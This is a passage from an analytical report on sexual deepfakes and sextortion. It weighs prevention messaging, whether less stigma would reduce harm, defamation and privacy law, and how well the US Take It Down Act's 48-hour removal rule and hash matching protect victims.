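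A fall in reports would be just as hard to interpret, because companies can't report messages they can't read and blackmailers increasingly move their targets to encrypted apps. The IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards* cites a 77% rise in young people's reports to Report Remove as a mark of the campaign's success. But reports also rose steeply in 2025, after the original six weeks of advertising had ended, so much of the growth may have other causes.

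Hotlines could learn more by asking each young person how long ago the threats began and whether they had already paid. If campaigns work, victims should come forward sooner, and a larger share should do so before paying, whatever happens to the total number of reports. Asking teenagers the same survey questions every year would show whether the number of victims is changing.

### Whether "think before you share" blames the victim

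Critics of prevention campaigns object that a slogan such as "think before you share" implies that a victim didn't think. *Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* cites research showing that people often partly blame victims for sharing an intimate image. A boy who expects that reaction has another reason not to tell anyone.

The objection can be right even if the advice prevents some cases. Suppose 100 boys in a city would send a picture and be blackmailed, and half of them would tell someone, leaving 50 to face the threat alone. If a campaign persuaded 20 of the 100 not to send a picture, but its tone cut the share of victims who tell someone from 50% to 35%, then 52 of the remaining 80 would face the threat alone. The campaign would reduce the number of victims but slightly increase the number in the most dangerous position.

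There is little sign that Think Before You Share had this effect. Visits to the reporting service went up while the campaign ran, most sharply in the group that included the service's youngest users. One 18-year-old said in the survey that the campaign was "very much on the side of victims" and did not degrade people for making a mistake. But the survey didn't test the objection directly, because it didn't ask whether viewers would blame a friend who had shared a picture, or whether they would now find it harder to tell an adult.

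Most organizations now combine reassurance with advice on prevention. In NSPCC's *Childline data reveals boys are most vulnerable to 'sextortion'*, for example, Childline tells boys that falling victim "isn't their fault" and advises them to pause and think about the consequences before sharing anything. The two messages are compatible, just as advising people to lock their doors doesn't excuse burglars. The order probably matters, though, because organizations can't choose who sees an advertisement. Under one of the British police posts, a user commented, "Seeing this while getting pressured". Someone being pressured can still decide not to send a picture, but someone who sent one an hour ago needs to hear first that he can get help.

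Advice to think before sharing an image also doesn't help people whose blackmailers made the image with AI or secretly recorded a video call. As such cases become more common, campaigns have more reason to lead with what to do after a threat, because that advice applies however the blackmailer got the image. The advice needs some adjustment for victims who know the blackmailer, since they can't easily block someone they see at school every day. Girls who contact Childline describe pressure to send images more often than demands for money, so a campaign that only shows foreign gangs asking boys for gift cards could leave these girls unsure whether the help is meant for them.

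## Whether less stigma would make sexual deepfakes less harmful

Sextortion campaigns tell teenagers that the blackmail is not their fault. Some legal scholars go further and argue that exposure itself would hurt much less if nobody thought worse of the person shown. This is partly true of sexual deepfakes. Less stigma would protect victims from being judged, even by people who know the image is fake. It would do little about the use of their likeness without consent or about threats from strangers. Comparable stigmas have also taken decades to fade.

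### The case for changing how people react

In 2023, girls at a New Jersey high school learned that boys were sharing AI-made nude images of them in group chats. The girls never saw the images. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, a student article in the Michigan Law Review, describes them crying in the hallways and wondering where the pictures would turn up.

Presumably they were afraid of what classmates, parents and future employers would think. *Speaking Back to Sexual Privacy Invasions* (Dvoskin, 2024) argues that part of the harm comes from how society interprets the exposure, so reformers should try to change that interpretation as well as prevent the exposure. Dvoskin criticizes platforms such as Meta for removing sexual images in the name of protecting victims. In her view, the bans reinforce the idea that nudity is shameful. If more people chose to post nude pictures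 of themselves, a picture posted against someone's will would carry less meaning.

In a review of the article for the online law journal Jotwell, Scott Skinner-Thompson compares the idea to movements that encouraged people to come out as gay or to talk openly about their abortions. He notes that Dvoskin expects the social harm to shrink but not disappear, and accepts that victims would still lose control over their images. A witness at a Canadian parliamentary hearing (openparliament.ca) raised the same issue, asking why a nude image of a woman "is so damaging."

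The case of Lori Douglas, a Canadian judge, shows how much the harm from a sexual image can depend on other people's reactions. After someone put nude photos of her online without her consent, the authorities investigated whether she was fit to be a judge. The photos had no bearing on how well she decided cases. They were real, but a convincing fake could have led to the same investigation. In a survey by Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace, which the Michigan article cites, participants expected a pornographic deepfake to hurt the depicted person's job prospects and general reputation.

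### Saying that a real image is fake

Deepfakes might even help people whose real intimate images leak. Once everyone knows how easy it is to fake a nude, the victim of a leak can say that hers is fake, which is a more sympathetic use of the liar's dividend. In the bribery experiment described earlier, a false deepfake label made viewers less likely to believe a real confession, so a denial can persuade some people. But that label came from the researchers, and a victim's own denial would probably persuade fewer people, especially if the leaker can show where the image came from.

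The benefit also depends on harm to other people. Suppose the victim of a leaked image loses 100 units of reputation when everyone believes it is real. Fakes then spread until four out of five such images are fake, and nobody can tell which. If viewers take this into account and don't hold fakes against anyone, each person shown loses 20 units. The victim of the leak loses 80 fewer units, but four other people now lose 20 each, so the total is still 100. If viewers hold a fake against the person half as much as a real image, each person loses 60 units and the total rises to 300. Deniability is some consolation if fakes are going to spread anyway, but a poor reason to tolerate them.

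Some artificial images also reveal something true. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (Sultana, Saha and colleagues, 2026) quotes a woman who had used an app with a former boyfriend to make videos of the two of them kissing and hugging. After she married, he sent the videos to her husband, and she was terrified of a divorce. Telling her husband that an app had made the videos would not have hidden the old relationship.

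### Five parts of the harm

A sexual deepfake can hurt someone in several ways, and less stigma would help with some of them much more than others.

| Part of the harm | Would less stigma help? |
|---|---|
| People believe the image is real | Yes, because the belief would cost the victim less |
| People judge her although they know it is fake | Yes, directly |
| Someone used her likeness without her consent | Hardly |
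| Harassers use the image to threaten or silence her | Partly |
| She fears where the image will surface | Partly |

Labels and corrections can also reduce the part of the harm that comes from false belief, but they often arrive too late. According to research cited in the Michigan article, most employers look applicants up online, tend to reject those with inappropriate images, and rarely consider whether an image is fake. An applicant who never hears why she was turned down can't correct the mistake. But an employer who saw nothing wrong with a nude picture would have no reason to reject her for it.

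People may judge someone for an image they know is fake because they still associate that person with what it shows. *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025) cites psychological experiments in which saying that someone called Jeanie did *not* slap her little brother hurt her reputation about as much as saying that she did. Labeling an image as fake does little to prevent this, so reducing stigma could help in a way that better detection can't.

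A case from interviews by Sultana and colleagues shows how such judgment can harm victims. Riya, a 23-year-old university student in Bangladesh, was active in several student organizations when other students circulated explicit images with her face on them. People pressured her to resign from all of the organizations. After her family found out, her mother wanted her to drop out and move away from the university, though the researchers don't report whether she did. Riya wanted legal help but feared that a complaint would attract media attention and provoke the people who had targeted her.

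Other women described the same double standard. One said that if a deepfake of a girl spreads, everyone assumes she must be "bad", while people would excuse a boy. Another could not imagine how she would explain such an image to her parents, because the subject is taboo. A third expected the police to ask, "Why did you share your photos on social media in the first place?" The researchers spoke to only 15 women, not all of them victims, so the interviews can't show how common these reactions are. But Riya's case makes Dvoskin's argument more convincing, because much of what she stood to lose depended on how her family and fellow students responded.

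Harassment depends less on shame. A fake sexual video of the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub went viral, and a wave of abuse followed. Ayyub could tell that the body wasn't hers, but she was still hospitalized with heart palpitations and anxiety, and later said that she had begun to censor herself online. Harassers choose sexual images partly because a double standard makes them effective against women, so less stigma might make the images less effective, but it would not stop someone from sending death threats.

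Less stigma might also ease victims' fear of where an image will surface. After trolls made fake pornography of a Florida politician, she imagined having to explain it to a future employer or a school board, and decided not to take the exam to become a teacher. She might well have taken it if she had expected them not to care. But some abusers also publish victims' addresses and phone numbers, which gives victims reason to fear who will turn up, even if their neighbors don't care about nudity.

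### What would still be wrong if nobody judged

In a society with no shame about sex, nobody would think less of a woman because a colleague had made a realistic deepfake video of himself having sex with her. But if she found out about it, she might still feel that he had used her.

Benn's *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* explains why the woman depicted would have a legitimate complaint. Consenting to sex is different from consenting to a picture of it. If a hidden camera films a couple having sex in a holiday rental, both may have agreed to the sex, but neither agreed to the recording. A sexual picture therefore needs its own consent. Benn argues that this is true even if no sex took place, because the picture is still of the person. People can recognize her in it, and its maker started from a photograph of her. Altering that photograph doesn't remove the need for consent, just as adding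 a filter to a real nude wouldn't.

Benn also argues that stigma isn't the only objection to a fake. If the objection were only that people will ridicule the victim, it would disappear as soon as they learned to see her as a victim, and Benn doesn't believe the objection is so "fleeting". A deepfake can also wrong someone by showing her having a kind of sex that nobody around her disapproves of.

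This is a strong argument that destigmatization can't make sexual deepfakes acceptable. It doesn't show how much suffering would remain, because Benn describes a wrong and doesn't measure distress. Someone who agrees with Dvoskin could reply that people care so much about controlling sexual images because of the shame attached to them, which is probably partly true. But people also object when somebody reads their diary, even if it contains nothing shameful, so some of the distress would probably remain without the stigma.

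Writers disagree more about images that the maker never shows to anyone. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) want to make it a crime simply to create a sexually explicit deepfake without consent, and Benn's argument supports the view that the person shown has a complaint. Keren-Paz would not let her sue over an image made only for the maker's own use, because he considers it closer to fantasy, but he sees a good case for liability if she finds out. Less stigma wouldn't settle this dispute, because no one else has seen the image to judge her for it.

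### How much people blame the victim

Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, measured blame in an experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each participant saw one of six AI-generated nudes, showing a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. Participants imagined that someone had taken a clothed photo from the person's social media page, used an app to "undress" it, and shared the result on the same platform. They then rated how much they agreed with statements about the person, for example that they should not have posed for the original photo if they didn't want it made into a deepfake.

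On a scale from 1 to 5, Americans rated the victim's blame at about 2.6 on average for the creation of the image and 2.7 for its sharing. In the other two countries, both averages were about 2.3. The perpetrator's responsibility averaged well above 4 in all three countries. Most people held the perpetrator more responsible, but many didn't regard the victim as entirely blameless. Answers about blame varied widely, so a minority may have blamed the victim heavily.

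Everyone in the experiment knew the image was fake, so the blame can't have come from a belief that the person had posed nude. But nobody judged a real leaked image, so the results don't show whether knowing an image is fake reduces blame. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants would hire the person or want her as a friend. People can consider a woman completely innocent and still avoid her. An employer, for example, might not hire her because he wants to avoid awkward questions from clients.

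Men and women in the experiment did not differ significantly in how much they blamed the victim. Men rated the harm a little lower (4.0 for sharing, compared with 4.3 among women) and held perpetrators slightly less responsible. Americans rated the harm of creating the image lower when it showed a Black woman (3.8) than when it showed an East Asian or a white woman (about 4.1 each). These differences are small, but they suggest that a campaign aimed at men should put at least as much effort into explaining the harm as into arguing that the victim isn't to blame.

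*'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), a larger survey that presented hypothetical cases to 7,231 people in the same three countries, found strong public condemnation of the abuse. Respondents knew little about the technology, and their views varied with who the target was and how the perpetrator used the image. But people who condemn the perpetrator aren't necessarily kind to the victim. Riya's mother may well have despised the students who made the images and still wanted her daughter to come home.

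### Removing blame without excusing the abuse

People can try to reduce stigma by saying either that the victim did nothing wrong or that such images are no big deal. The difference matters because perpetrators also like to say the images are no big deal.

Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 victims and 10 perpetrators in Australia for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*. They warn that treating the practice as normal and playing down its harm may make it harder to prevent and respond to. Many participants said that perpetrators were motivated by praise from peers for their technical skill, according to Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*. Perpetrators often called the images a joke, which the university says makes the abuse harder to recognize and report. Lawmakers can also play down the harm. Before 2023, sexual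 deepfakes were left out of the law on intimate images in England and Wales on the grounds that they were fake and therefore less harmful.

Victims sometimes play down the harm too. Culture Reframed's *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, a summary of the interviews by a group critical of pornography, describes this as a way for victims to cope and for perpetrators to justify themselves. A victim who decides that the picture doesn't matter may suffer less, and nobody should try to talk her out of it. But if a school tells her that it doesn't matter, she may see no point in reporting the next one.

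Playing down the harm may also lead to more deepfakes. A study summarized in Culture Reframed's *Exploring a potential link between personality traits sexual assault attitudes* found that people who excuse or minimize sexual harm were more willing to make deepfake pornography. Blaming the victim did not predict willingness. The study measured what people said they would do, and a correlation doesn't show that their attitudes caused their willingness. Still, the finding is consistent with a survey cited by Flynn and colleagues, in which Americans who found it acceptable to create deepfakes most often said the reason was that it did no harm.

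Treating the images as normal could reduce the harm per image but increase the number of images. If it cut the harm per image by 30% and led people to make 50% more images, total harm would rise by 5%. No longer blaming victims seems to carry much less of this risk, because people would still condemn the makers.

Dvoskin's proposal lies somewhere between the two. She wants platforms to allow nudity that people share by choice, and doesn't defend images made or shared against someone's will. Her plan depends on viewers respecting that distinction, and it isn't clear that a 14-year-old with an undressing app would. It also depends on some people volunteering to post the first nude pictures while employers still hold such pictures against applicants.

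Law could help to keep the distinction clear. The legal scholar Danielle Citron treats control over intimate images as a basis of dignity and sexual autonomy, so on her account a deepfake wrongs its victim even if it brings no disgrace. A later paper, *The Expressive Power of Protecting Intimate Privacy* (Citron, Penney and Ingber, 2025), suggests that legal protection could send a message that society values victims, but accepts that such claims need proof. Similarly, Eaton and colleagues suggest that Americans in their experiment may have blamed victims more partly because the United States had no national law against creating sexual deepfakes when the experiment ran in November 2024. The experiment was not designed to test this, and the researchers also mention political differences between the countries.

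### The defamation dilemma

The conflict between rejecting a prejudice and helping its victims is sharpest in defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. A realistic sexual deepfake falsely implies that the woman it depicts posed for it or took part in pornography. The Michigan article discusses whether a court should treat that implication as damaging.

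If the court accepts that people think less of a woman for posing nude, a woman shown in a sexual deepfake can win compensation, but the ruling may seem to confirm that posing nude is a disgrace. If the court decides that nobody *should* think less of her, it rejects the prejudice, but a woman who has lost a job offer because of the deepfake gets nothing.

American courts have taken both approaches to other prejudices. In 1888, Louisiana's highest court upheld a judgment for a white man who had been falsely called Black. The judges said they were treating the state's racial prejudices "simply as facts". In 2004, a federal court in Massachusetts refused to treat a false suggestion that a man was gay as automatically defamatory, because it did not want to validate prejudice. A California court reasoned the same way in 2017, when the fitness instructor Richard Simmons sued the National Enquirer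 for claiming that he had changed sex. The court accepted that many people would think less of him if they believed the story, but refused to give that prejudice legal recognition.

Supporters of this approach believe that court rulings have symbolic importance, and that compensating the victim makes the people who look down on her seem more respectable. That may be a reasonable worry about a famous case, but as critics point out, few people read court opinions, and a judge can award damages while stating that the prejudice is wrong.

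Refusing compensation can also reward the worst offenders. The article draws on the case of Patrick Carey, who posted fake sexual images of former classmates on Long Island, along with their names, addresses and phone numbers, and invited strangers to harass them. Carey said he enjoyed it when users of the site "shamed girls". If a victim sued such a man for defamation, he could argue that no decent person would think less of a woman for posing nude, and the court might have to agree.

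The article concludes that courts should acknowledge the prejudice without endorsing it, and compensate the victim. This seems right, because her loss is real, while the effect of one ruling on public opinion is speculative. Courts could also stop presuming that such an image damages a reputation but still compensate for losses the victim can prove. That would help a woman whose job offer was withdrawn, but not one who lost friends and can't prove that the image was the reason.

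A defamation claim will also usually fail if the maker clearly marks the image as fake, because the image is then not a false statement of fact. In an English case described by Keren-Paz, a newspaper printed pictures in which the makers of a pornographic computer game had put two television actors' faces on other people's bodies. The actors lost because the text explained that the pictures were fake.

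Keren-Paz thinks privacy law deals with both problems better. He argues that if a subject is private, so is any claim about it, true or false. Someone's naked body is private, so publishing any sexual image of an identifiable person invades her privacy. She doesn't have to prove that the image lowers her in anyone's eyes, and the court doesn't have to decide whether it should. She also doesn't have to say whether the image is real, which would give victims of real leaks some of the benefit of deniability without requiring them to lie.

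Keren-Paz is less certain about obvious fakes, because suing over them could restrict satire. In 2015, a leaflet for a concert in Israel showed the politician Ayelet Shaked half-naked, with an armband resembling a swastika. He regards the armband as a vile but fair attack on her politics, and the nudity as an attack on her as a woman. Benn rejects the privacy argument altogether. She argues that a fake made from public photos reveals nothing about the person's private life, so the violation is the lack of consent. This disagreement matters less to a victim than whether the courts in her country accept either argument.

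### How quickly a stigma can fade

American rulings on false claims that someone is gay give a rough idea of how long a stigma can last. In 1984, a New York appeals court held that such a claim could be defamatory because many people still considered homosexuality immoral. In 2008, a federal court in New York still treated such a claim as so damaging that the victim did not have to prove a loss. A year later, in a different case, the same court cited opinion polls on gay marriage and found that attitudes had changed too much to presume damage, although gay people still faced prejudice. A New York appeals court did not overrule the 1984 decision until 2020.

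That took 36 years. Public opinion may have changed faster, since courts can only rule on the cases they get. But gay people also had a large political movement and could change their relatives' minds by coming out to them. Deepfake victims rarely choose to go public, and many are teenagers who will have left school long before attitudes change that much. Attitudes also change unevenly. In some Vietnamese refugee communities in the United States, an accusation of communism is still devastating, although many other Americans would hardly care.

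Less stigma among the people around a victim could help her even if the rest of the country doesn't change its mind. Most of Riya's losses depended on how her parents, other students and the local police responded. Eaton and colleagues recommend training police, health workers, teachers and victim support staff about bias and the harms of digital sexual abuse. They cite programs on sexual violence in general that reduced men's belief in myths about rape, but none that has reduced the stigma of sexual deepfakes. They list developing and testing the training as future research.

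A useful trial would give randomly chosen schools lessons on how to treat a classmate after a deepfake of them spreads. Some months later, researchers could describe a deepfake of a girl to students in all the schools and ask whether they would sit with her, vote for her as class representative or forward the picture. They should also record how many students report actual deepfakes to a teacher and how many admit to making one. If the lessons made students kinder to the girl but more willing to make deepfakes, they would have taught students to accept making deepfakes as well as to accept the victims.

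## Removal deadlines and the Take It Down Act

Platforms can remove a sexual deepfake within minutes, even though attitudes toward victims may take decades to change. The Take It Down Act, a US law, gives victims a new right by requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. But most people who will ever see a post on a busy social media feed see it within hours, and the websites where images stay up for months often ignore requests.

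### What the law requires

Congress passed the Act in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on May 19. The law immediately made it a crime, in certain circumstances, to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, which it calls "digital forgeries" (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). Platforms had another year to set up a removal process. Until then, they could design their own reporting procedures, such as those De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues examined in *Reporting Revenge Porn* (2021).

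The removal rules cover websites, apps and other services where users post their own material, which probably includes social media, messaging, gaming and image-sharing platforms. The person shown can ask for removal if their face or another identifying feature appears in or with the image. Someone they authorize, such as a child victim's parent, can also ask.

According to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid removal request must include the requester's physical or electronic signature, enough information for the platform to find the image, a brief statement that they believe in good faith that it was nonconsensual, and their contact details. The rules are the same for real and fake images, so a victim doesn't have to say whether hers is real.

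The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, though Orrick notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear.

Suppose a student posts an AI-made nude of a classmate on Monday at noon. The classmate hears about it on Thursday and sends the platform a valid removal request at noon that day. The platform has 48 hours to comply, so it can legally leave the image up until noon on Saturday, five days after it was posted. If she forgets to sign the request, the 48 hours don't begin until she corrects it.

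The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has enforced these rules since May 19, 2026. The FTC (2026) warned that a platform that breaks them could face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. Victims can use TakeItDown.ftc.gov to report a platform that misses the deadline or offers no way to request removal.

The penalty doesn't compensate the victim. To get money, she has to sue someone, usually the person who shared the image, under another law. Some states, including New York, allow such lawsuits over deepfakes. A 2022 federal law allows lawsuits over intimate images, but courts have yet to decide whether it covers fake ones, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*.

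### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC (2026) announced that, shortly before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. The agency then sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told them they seemed to be breaking the law because victims had no way to request removal.

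Federal prosecutors have also used the criminal part of the Act. Orrick reports two arrests by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from NCOSE, a campaign group that had lobbied for the Act, counts the first seizures of this kind as proof that the government is enforcing the law. The seizures show that the government can act against a site built around abuse, but not whether an ordinary platform removes a student's picture on time.

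There is hardly any public evidence on that question. The FTC doesn't seem to have sued a platform for missing the deadline or published the number of complaints it has received. In September it was still explaining to victims how to complain (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The data probably exist, because Orrick advises platforms to record every request and their response. If the FTC published the number of requests, the median response time and the share that platforms refused, outsiders could judge whether the law works.

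### How quickly people see an image

The benefit of removal depends on how many people would otherwise have seen the image later. If views fade steadily, so that each period of length *h* brings half as many new views as the one before, then removal at time *t* after posting prevents this share of all views:

share prevented = 2^(−t/h)

If a post's views have a half-life of 48 hours, removing it after 48 hours prevents half of them. If the half-life is 6 hours, removal at 48 hours prevents only 0.4%, because eight half-lives have already passed.

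Nobody seems to have measured the half-life of non-consensual intimate images, but researchers have measured it for other content. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) tracked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets and found that the median tweet received half of its first day's views within 79.5 minutes. *Characterizing the Life Cycle of Online News Stories Using Social Media Reactions* (2013) found average half-lives of 8 and 20 hours for two types of online news article, and cites an earlier finding of 36 hours. The table applies the formula to these figures and to an invented case of an image that people keep finding by searching for the victim's name.

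| Content | Half-life | Removed after 2 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tweet | 79.5 minutes | 35% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| News article, faster type | 8 hours | 84% | 13% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| News article, slower type | 20 hours | 93% | 44% | 19% | 2% |
| News article, earlier study | 36 hours | 96% | 63% | 40% | 10% |
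| Image found by name (invented) | 30 days | 99.8% | 98% | 95% | 89% |

A 48-hour deadline therefore does little to limit the first burst of attention on a social media feed, but it can help much more with an image that would otherwise turn up for years when an employer searches for someone's name. Platforms that obey the law can also differ greatly in how well they protect victims. For content with a half-life of 20 hours, removal after 2 hours prevents 93% of the views, while removal after 47 hours prevents about 20%.

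The formula underestimates how many views late removal can prevent, because views fade more slowly after the first rush than it predicts. It predicts that the median tweet gets almost no views after the first day. But among the tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues checked again, view counts rose by more than 10% between the first day and the third for about a third of them, and by more than 50% for one in 20. In the first 20 minutes, the rate of new views seemed to fall roughly in proportion to 1/*t*. If that pattern continued, a post would receive as many views between 48 and 480 hours as between 4.8 and 48 hours, so removing it after two days would still prevent many views.

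Views are also an imperfect measure of harm. A victim may be hurt more by one classmate seeing the image than by a thousand strangers, and anyone who saves it can post it again next year. Still, each view that removal prevents is one less chance for a classmate to see the image or for someone to save it.

### The delay before anyone asks

The time *t* in the formula is the sum of the time until the victim finds the image and sends a request and the time the platform takes to respond. Saving an hour in either part has the same benefit, but the law limits only the platform's response time.

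On big platforms, illegal content probably spends most of its time online before anyone reports it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a European Union database in which platforms record when someone posted an item and when they removed it. In 2024, the estimated average delay for illegal content was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Most of the YouTube cases concerned copyright, so that figure is a poor guide to delays for intimate images. For non-consensual intimate images on TikTok, the average was also 6 days, based on more than 12,000 cases. The platforms' own reports give a median response time of under 24 hours after a notification. If both sets of figures are right, most of the delay comes before the notification.

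Truong and colleagues simulated how removal affects the spread of illegal posts. They used Twitter data to build a network of about 10,000 accounts that posted and reshared messages. They removed each illegal message after a random delay, and varied the average delay. When the average was below nine hours, removal cut the spread of illegal content by at least about 95%. With an average of one day, it reduced views by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it barely changed the amount of illegal content in circulation.

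These results are more encouraging than the tweet figures, partly because removing a post early also prevents people from resharing it. When the average delay is one day, some posts disappear within an hour or two, and those early removals prevent the most views. But the simulation assumes that removal deletes a message from every feed, and it doesn't include people who save an image and upload it elsewhere, so it probably overstates how much removal helps a victim whose abuser is determined to keep posting.

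Victims also do most of the work of finding images. A shorter deadline wouldn't remove any of the steps that Qiwei Li of the University of Michigan describes: survivors still have to search for abusive content depicting them, document it, report it, check whether it is gone, and start again when it reappears on another site (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*).

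### Fifty reports to X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) describes an experiment that suggests why victims needed a legal right to removal. Li, Zhang and colleagues generated nude pictures of five women who didn't exist, and checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that the faces didn't resemble anyone real. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts.

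The researchers reported half of the posts as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules prohibited. They reported the other half as copyright violations under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which requires platforms to remove copied material promptly after a valid notice. In both cases, the person reporting claimed to be the woman in the picture.

X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours and took about 20 hours on average. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In the nudity group, it removed none of the 25 within three weeks and took no action against the accounts.

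Li concludes, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The contrast is too large to be chance, but the experiment tested only one platform, with new accounts whose posts received about eight views each. X might respond faster to a picture that thousands of people are looking at. Some of the reports may also have failed because X's nudity form required an official ID, which an invented woman can't have.

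Copyright is a poor substitute for a law about intimate images. The copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it, so a deepfake victim may own at most the copyright in the selfie that someone altered. A copyright notice to X also includes the victim's name and street address, which X passes on to the person who posted the picture.

The Take It Down Act gives reports of non-consensual images legal force similar to that of copyright notices, so X should now respond to them faster. But nobody seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' 2024 experiment since May 2026. A repeat would be cheap and could use almost the same procedure. Researchers should include several platforms and some pictures from accounts with many followers, and record whether each platform also removes unreported copies of a picture. In the original experiment, X left the other copies up when one was reported, even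 on the same account.

### Websites that ignore requests

A legal duty that works on X may not work on a small website abroad. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked copyright requests concerning intimate images at about 70,000 web addresses. Websites removed only 4% of the reported pages within 48 hours, and more than half were still up after 61 days. The sites most frequently reported for private images, as opposed to pirated commercial pornography, were small.

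The sample of requests probably makes websites look less cooperative than they are. The requests came from an archive to which Google and a few other large companies send the notices they receive. Many people write to Google only after the website has refused, so sites that had complied were less likely to appear. The requests also came almost entirely from performers whose commercial work had been copied, and only 50 of more than 1,500 concerned private images.

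Google removed nearly all of the reported pages from its search results within the 61 days, but took a median of 11.7 days. Delisting an image that people find by searching for a name can help almost as much as deleting it. If an image's daily views halve every 30 days, delisting it after 11.7 days would prevent about three quarters of the views that come through Google. The new deadline may not apply to search engines, because it isn't clear that they count as forums for users' posts.

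Sites dedicated to deepfakes differ in how they handle removal requests. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one that seems to ignore both copyright and Take It Down requests and offers no formal way to submit them. Another generally complies and keeps a growing list of people and companies that have asked it not to host their material. The imageboard 4chan explains how to submit a request, but it is harder to tell whether it complies.

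A 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro found that the Take It Down Act did not suppress activity on three such forums, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study of X's chatbot Grok. The result is discouraging for the criminal ban, but it is weaker evidence about the removal deadline, which took effect only in May 2026. A removal rule can also help individual victims without reducing the number of new images.

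Strict enforcement on large platforms may push abusers toward sites that ignore the law. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) warns that uneven moderation lets them move to less moderated spaces, and cites earlier research in which banning communities from one platform only shifted the content to others. It recommends stricter rules for payment processors, file-sharing services and sites that host AI models, which many abusers depend on wherever they post. Displacement still helps the victim somewhat, because an image on an obscure forum is less likely to reach her classmates than one on Instagram, though it helps less if the forum also publishes her address.

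### How platforms recognize copies

Removing one copy of an image achieves little if users can immediately upload it again. Hash matching can block these uploads without anyone storing the image. StopNCII.org does this for adults, and NCMEC runs a free service called Take It Down for images of people under 18. Despite the shared name, the service is separate from the Act and from the FTC's complaint website.

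The victim selects the image on her own phone or computer. Software on the device turns it into a short code, called a hash, and sends only the hash to the service. Participating platforms compare it with the hashes of images that users upload, and can block or review any matches. A victim of sextortion can do this before the blackmailer has posted anything. If it works, nobody on those platforms sees the image. A removal deadline can't achieve this because it applies only after an image has been posted.

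The simplest kind of hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the whole code. Perceptual hashing tolerates small changes. A basic version shrinks the image to a grid of 8 by 8 gray squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, giving a code of 64 ones and zeros. Resizing the picture might change two of the 64 digits, while cropping it might change 20. The platform has to decide how many digits can differ before two images no longer count as a match.

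Allowing more differences between codes catches more altered copies but also blocks more innocent pictures. If every digit were random, the codes of two unrelated images would differ in 10 or fewer places about once in 100 million comparisons. A platform that checks a million uploads against a million stored codes makes a trillion comparisons, so it would get about 10,000 false matches. Allowing only five differences would reduce the expected number to less than one, but more altered copies would get through. Real systems use longer codes, which make false matches less common but don't eliminate them.

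Li and colleagues call hash matching only a partial solution because people can edit an image enough to get past the filter. Orrick notes that perceptual hashing can detect altered copies, but it catches slight changes and misses larger ones. The Act only requires platforms to look for identical copies, so an abuser who crops the picture may force the victim to file a new request.

AI makes this weakness worse. A hash identifies one image, not the person in it, so an abuser with an undressing app can make another picture of the same woman in seconds, and it will have a different hash. A platform could search for her face instead, but it would then have to run facial recognition on everyone's uploads.

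Hash matching also requires the victim to have a copy of the image. The New Jersey schoolgirls never saw the pictures of themselves, so they had nothing to submit. The Act covers messaging services, but companies can't search encrypted chats for copies. A website that ignores removal requests is also unlikely to check its uploads against a list of hashes.

### Deadlines in other countries

Several countries set removal deadlines before the United States did, mostly for illegal content in general. According to Truong and colleagues, laws in Germany and Austria, and one the French parliament passed, required platforms to remove obviously illegal material within 24 hours and other illegal material within seven days. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since replaced these fixed limits with a duty to act "expeditiously".

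India has one of the shortest deadlines for removing intimate images. Its 2021 rules gave platforms 24 hours after a complaint from the person shown, and an amendment in February 2026 cut this to two hours. The same month, the British government announced plans for a 48-hour limit, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

If a victim complains as soon as an image appears, India's two-hour limit could prevent 35% of views for content that spreads like the median tweet, while a 48-hour limit would prevent almost none. But if she finds the image after three days, most of that advantage disappears. The shorter limit also leaves little time for a person to review the complaint, especially at night or in a language few moderators read.

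### Wrongful removal

Critics of short deadlines worry that platforms will remove lawful material without checking it. The incentive is easy to see with a rough calculation. A platform saves money by removing an image whenever

p × expected penalty > (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful removal,

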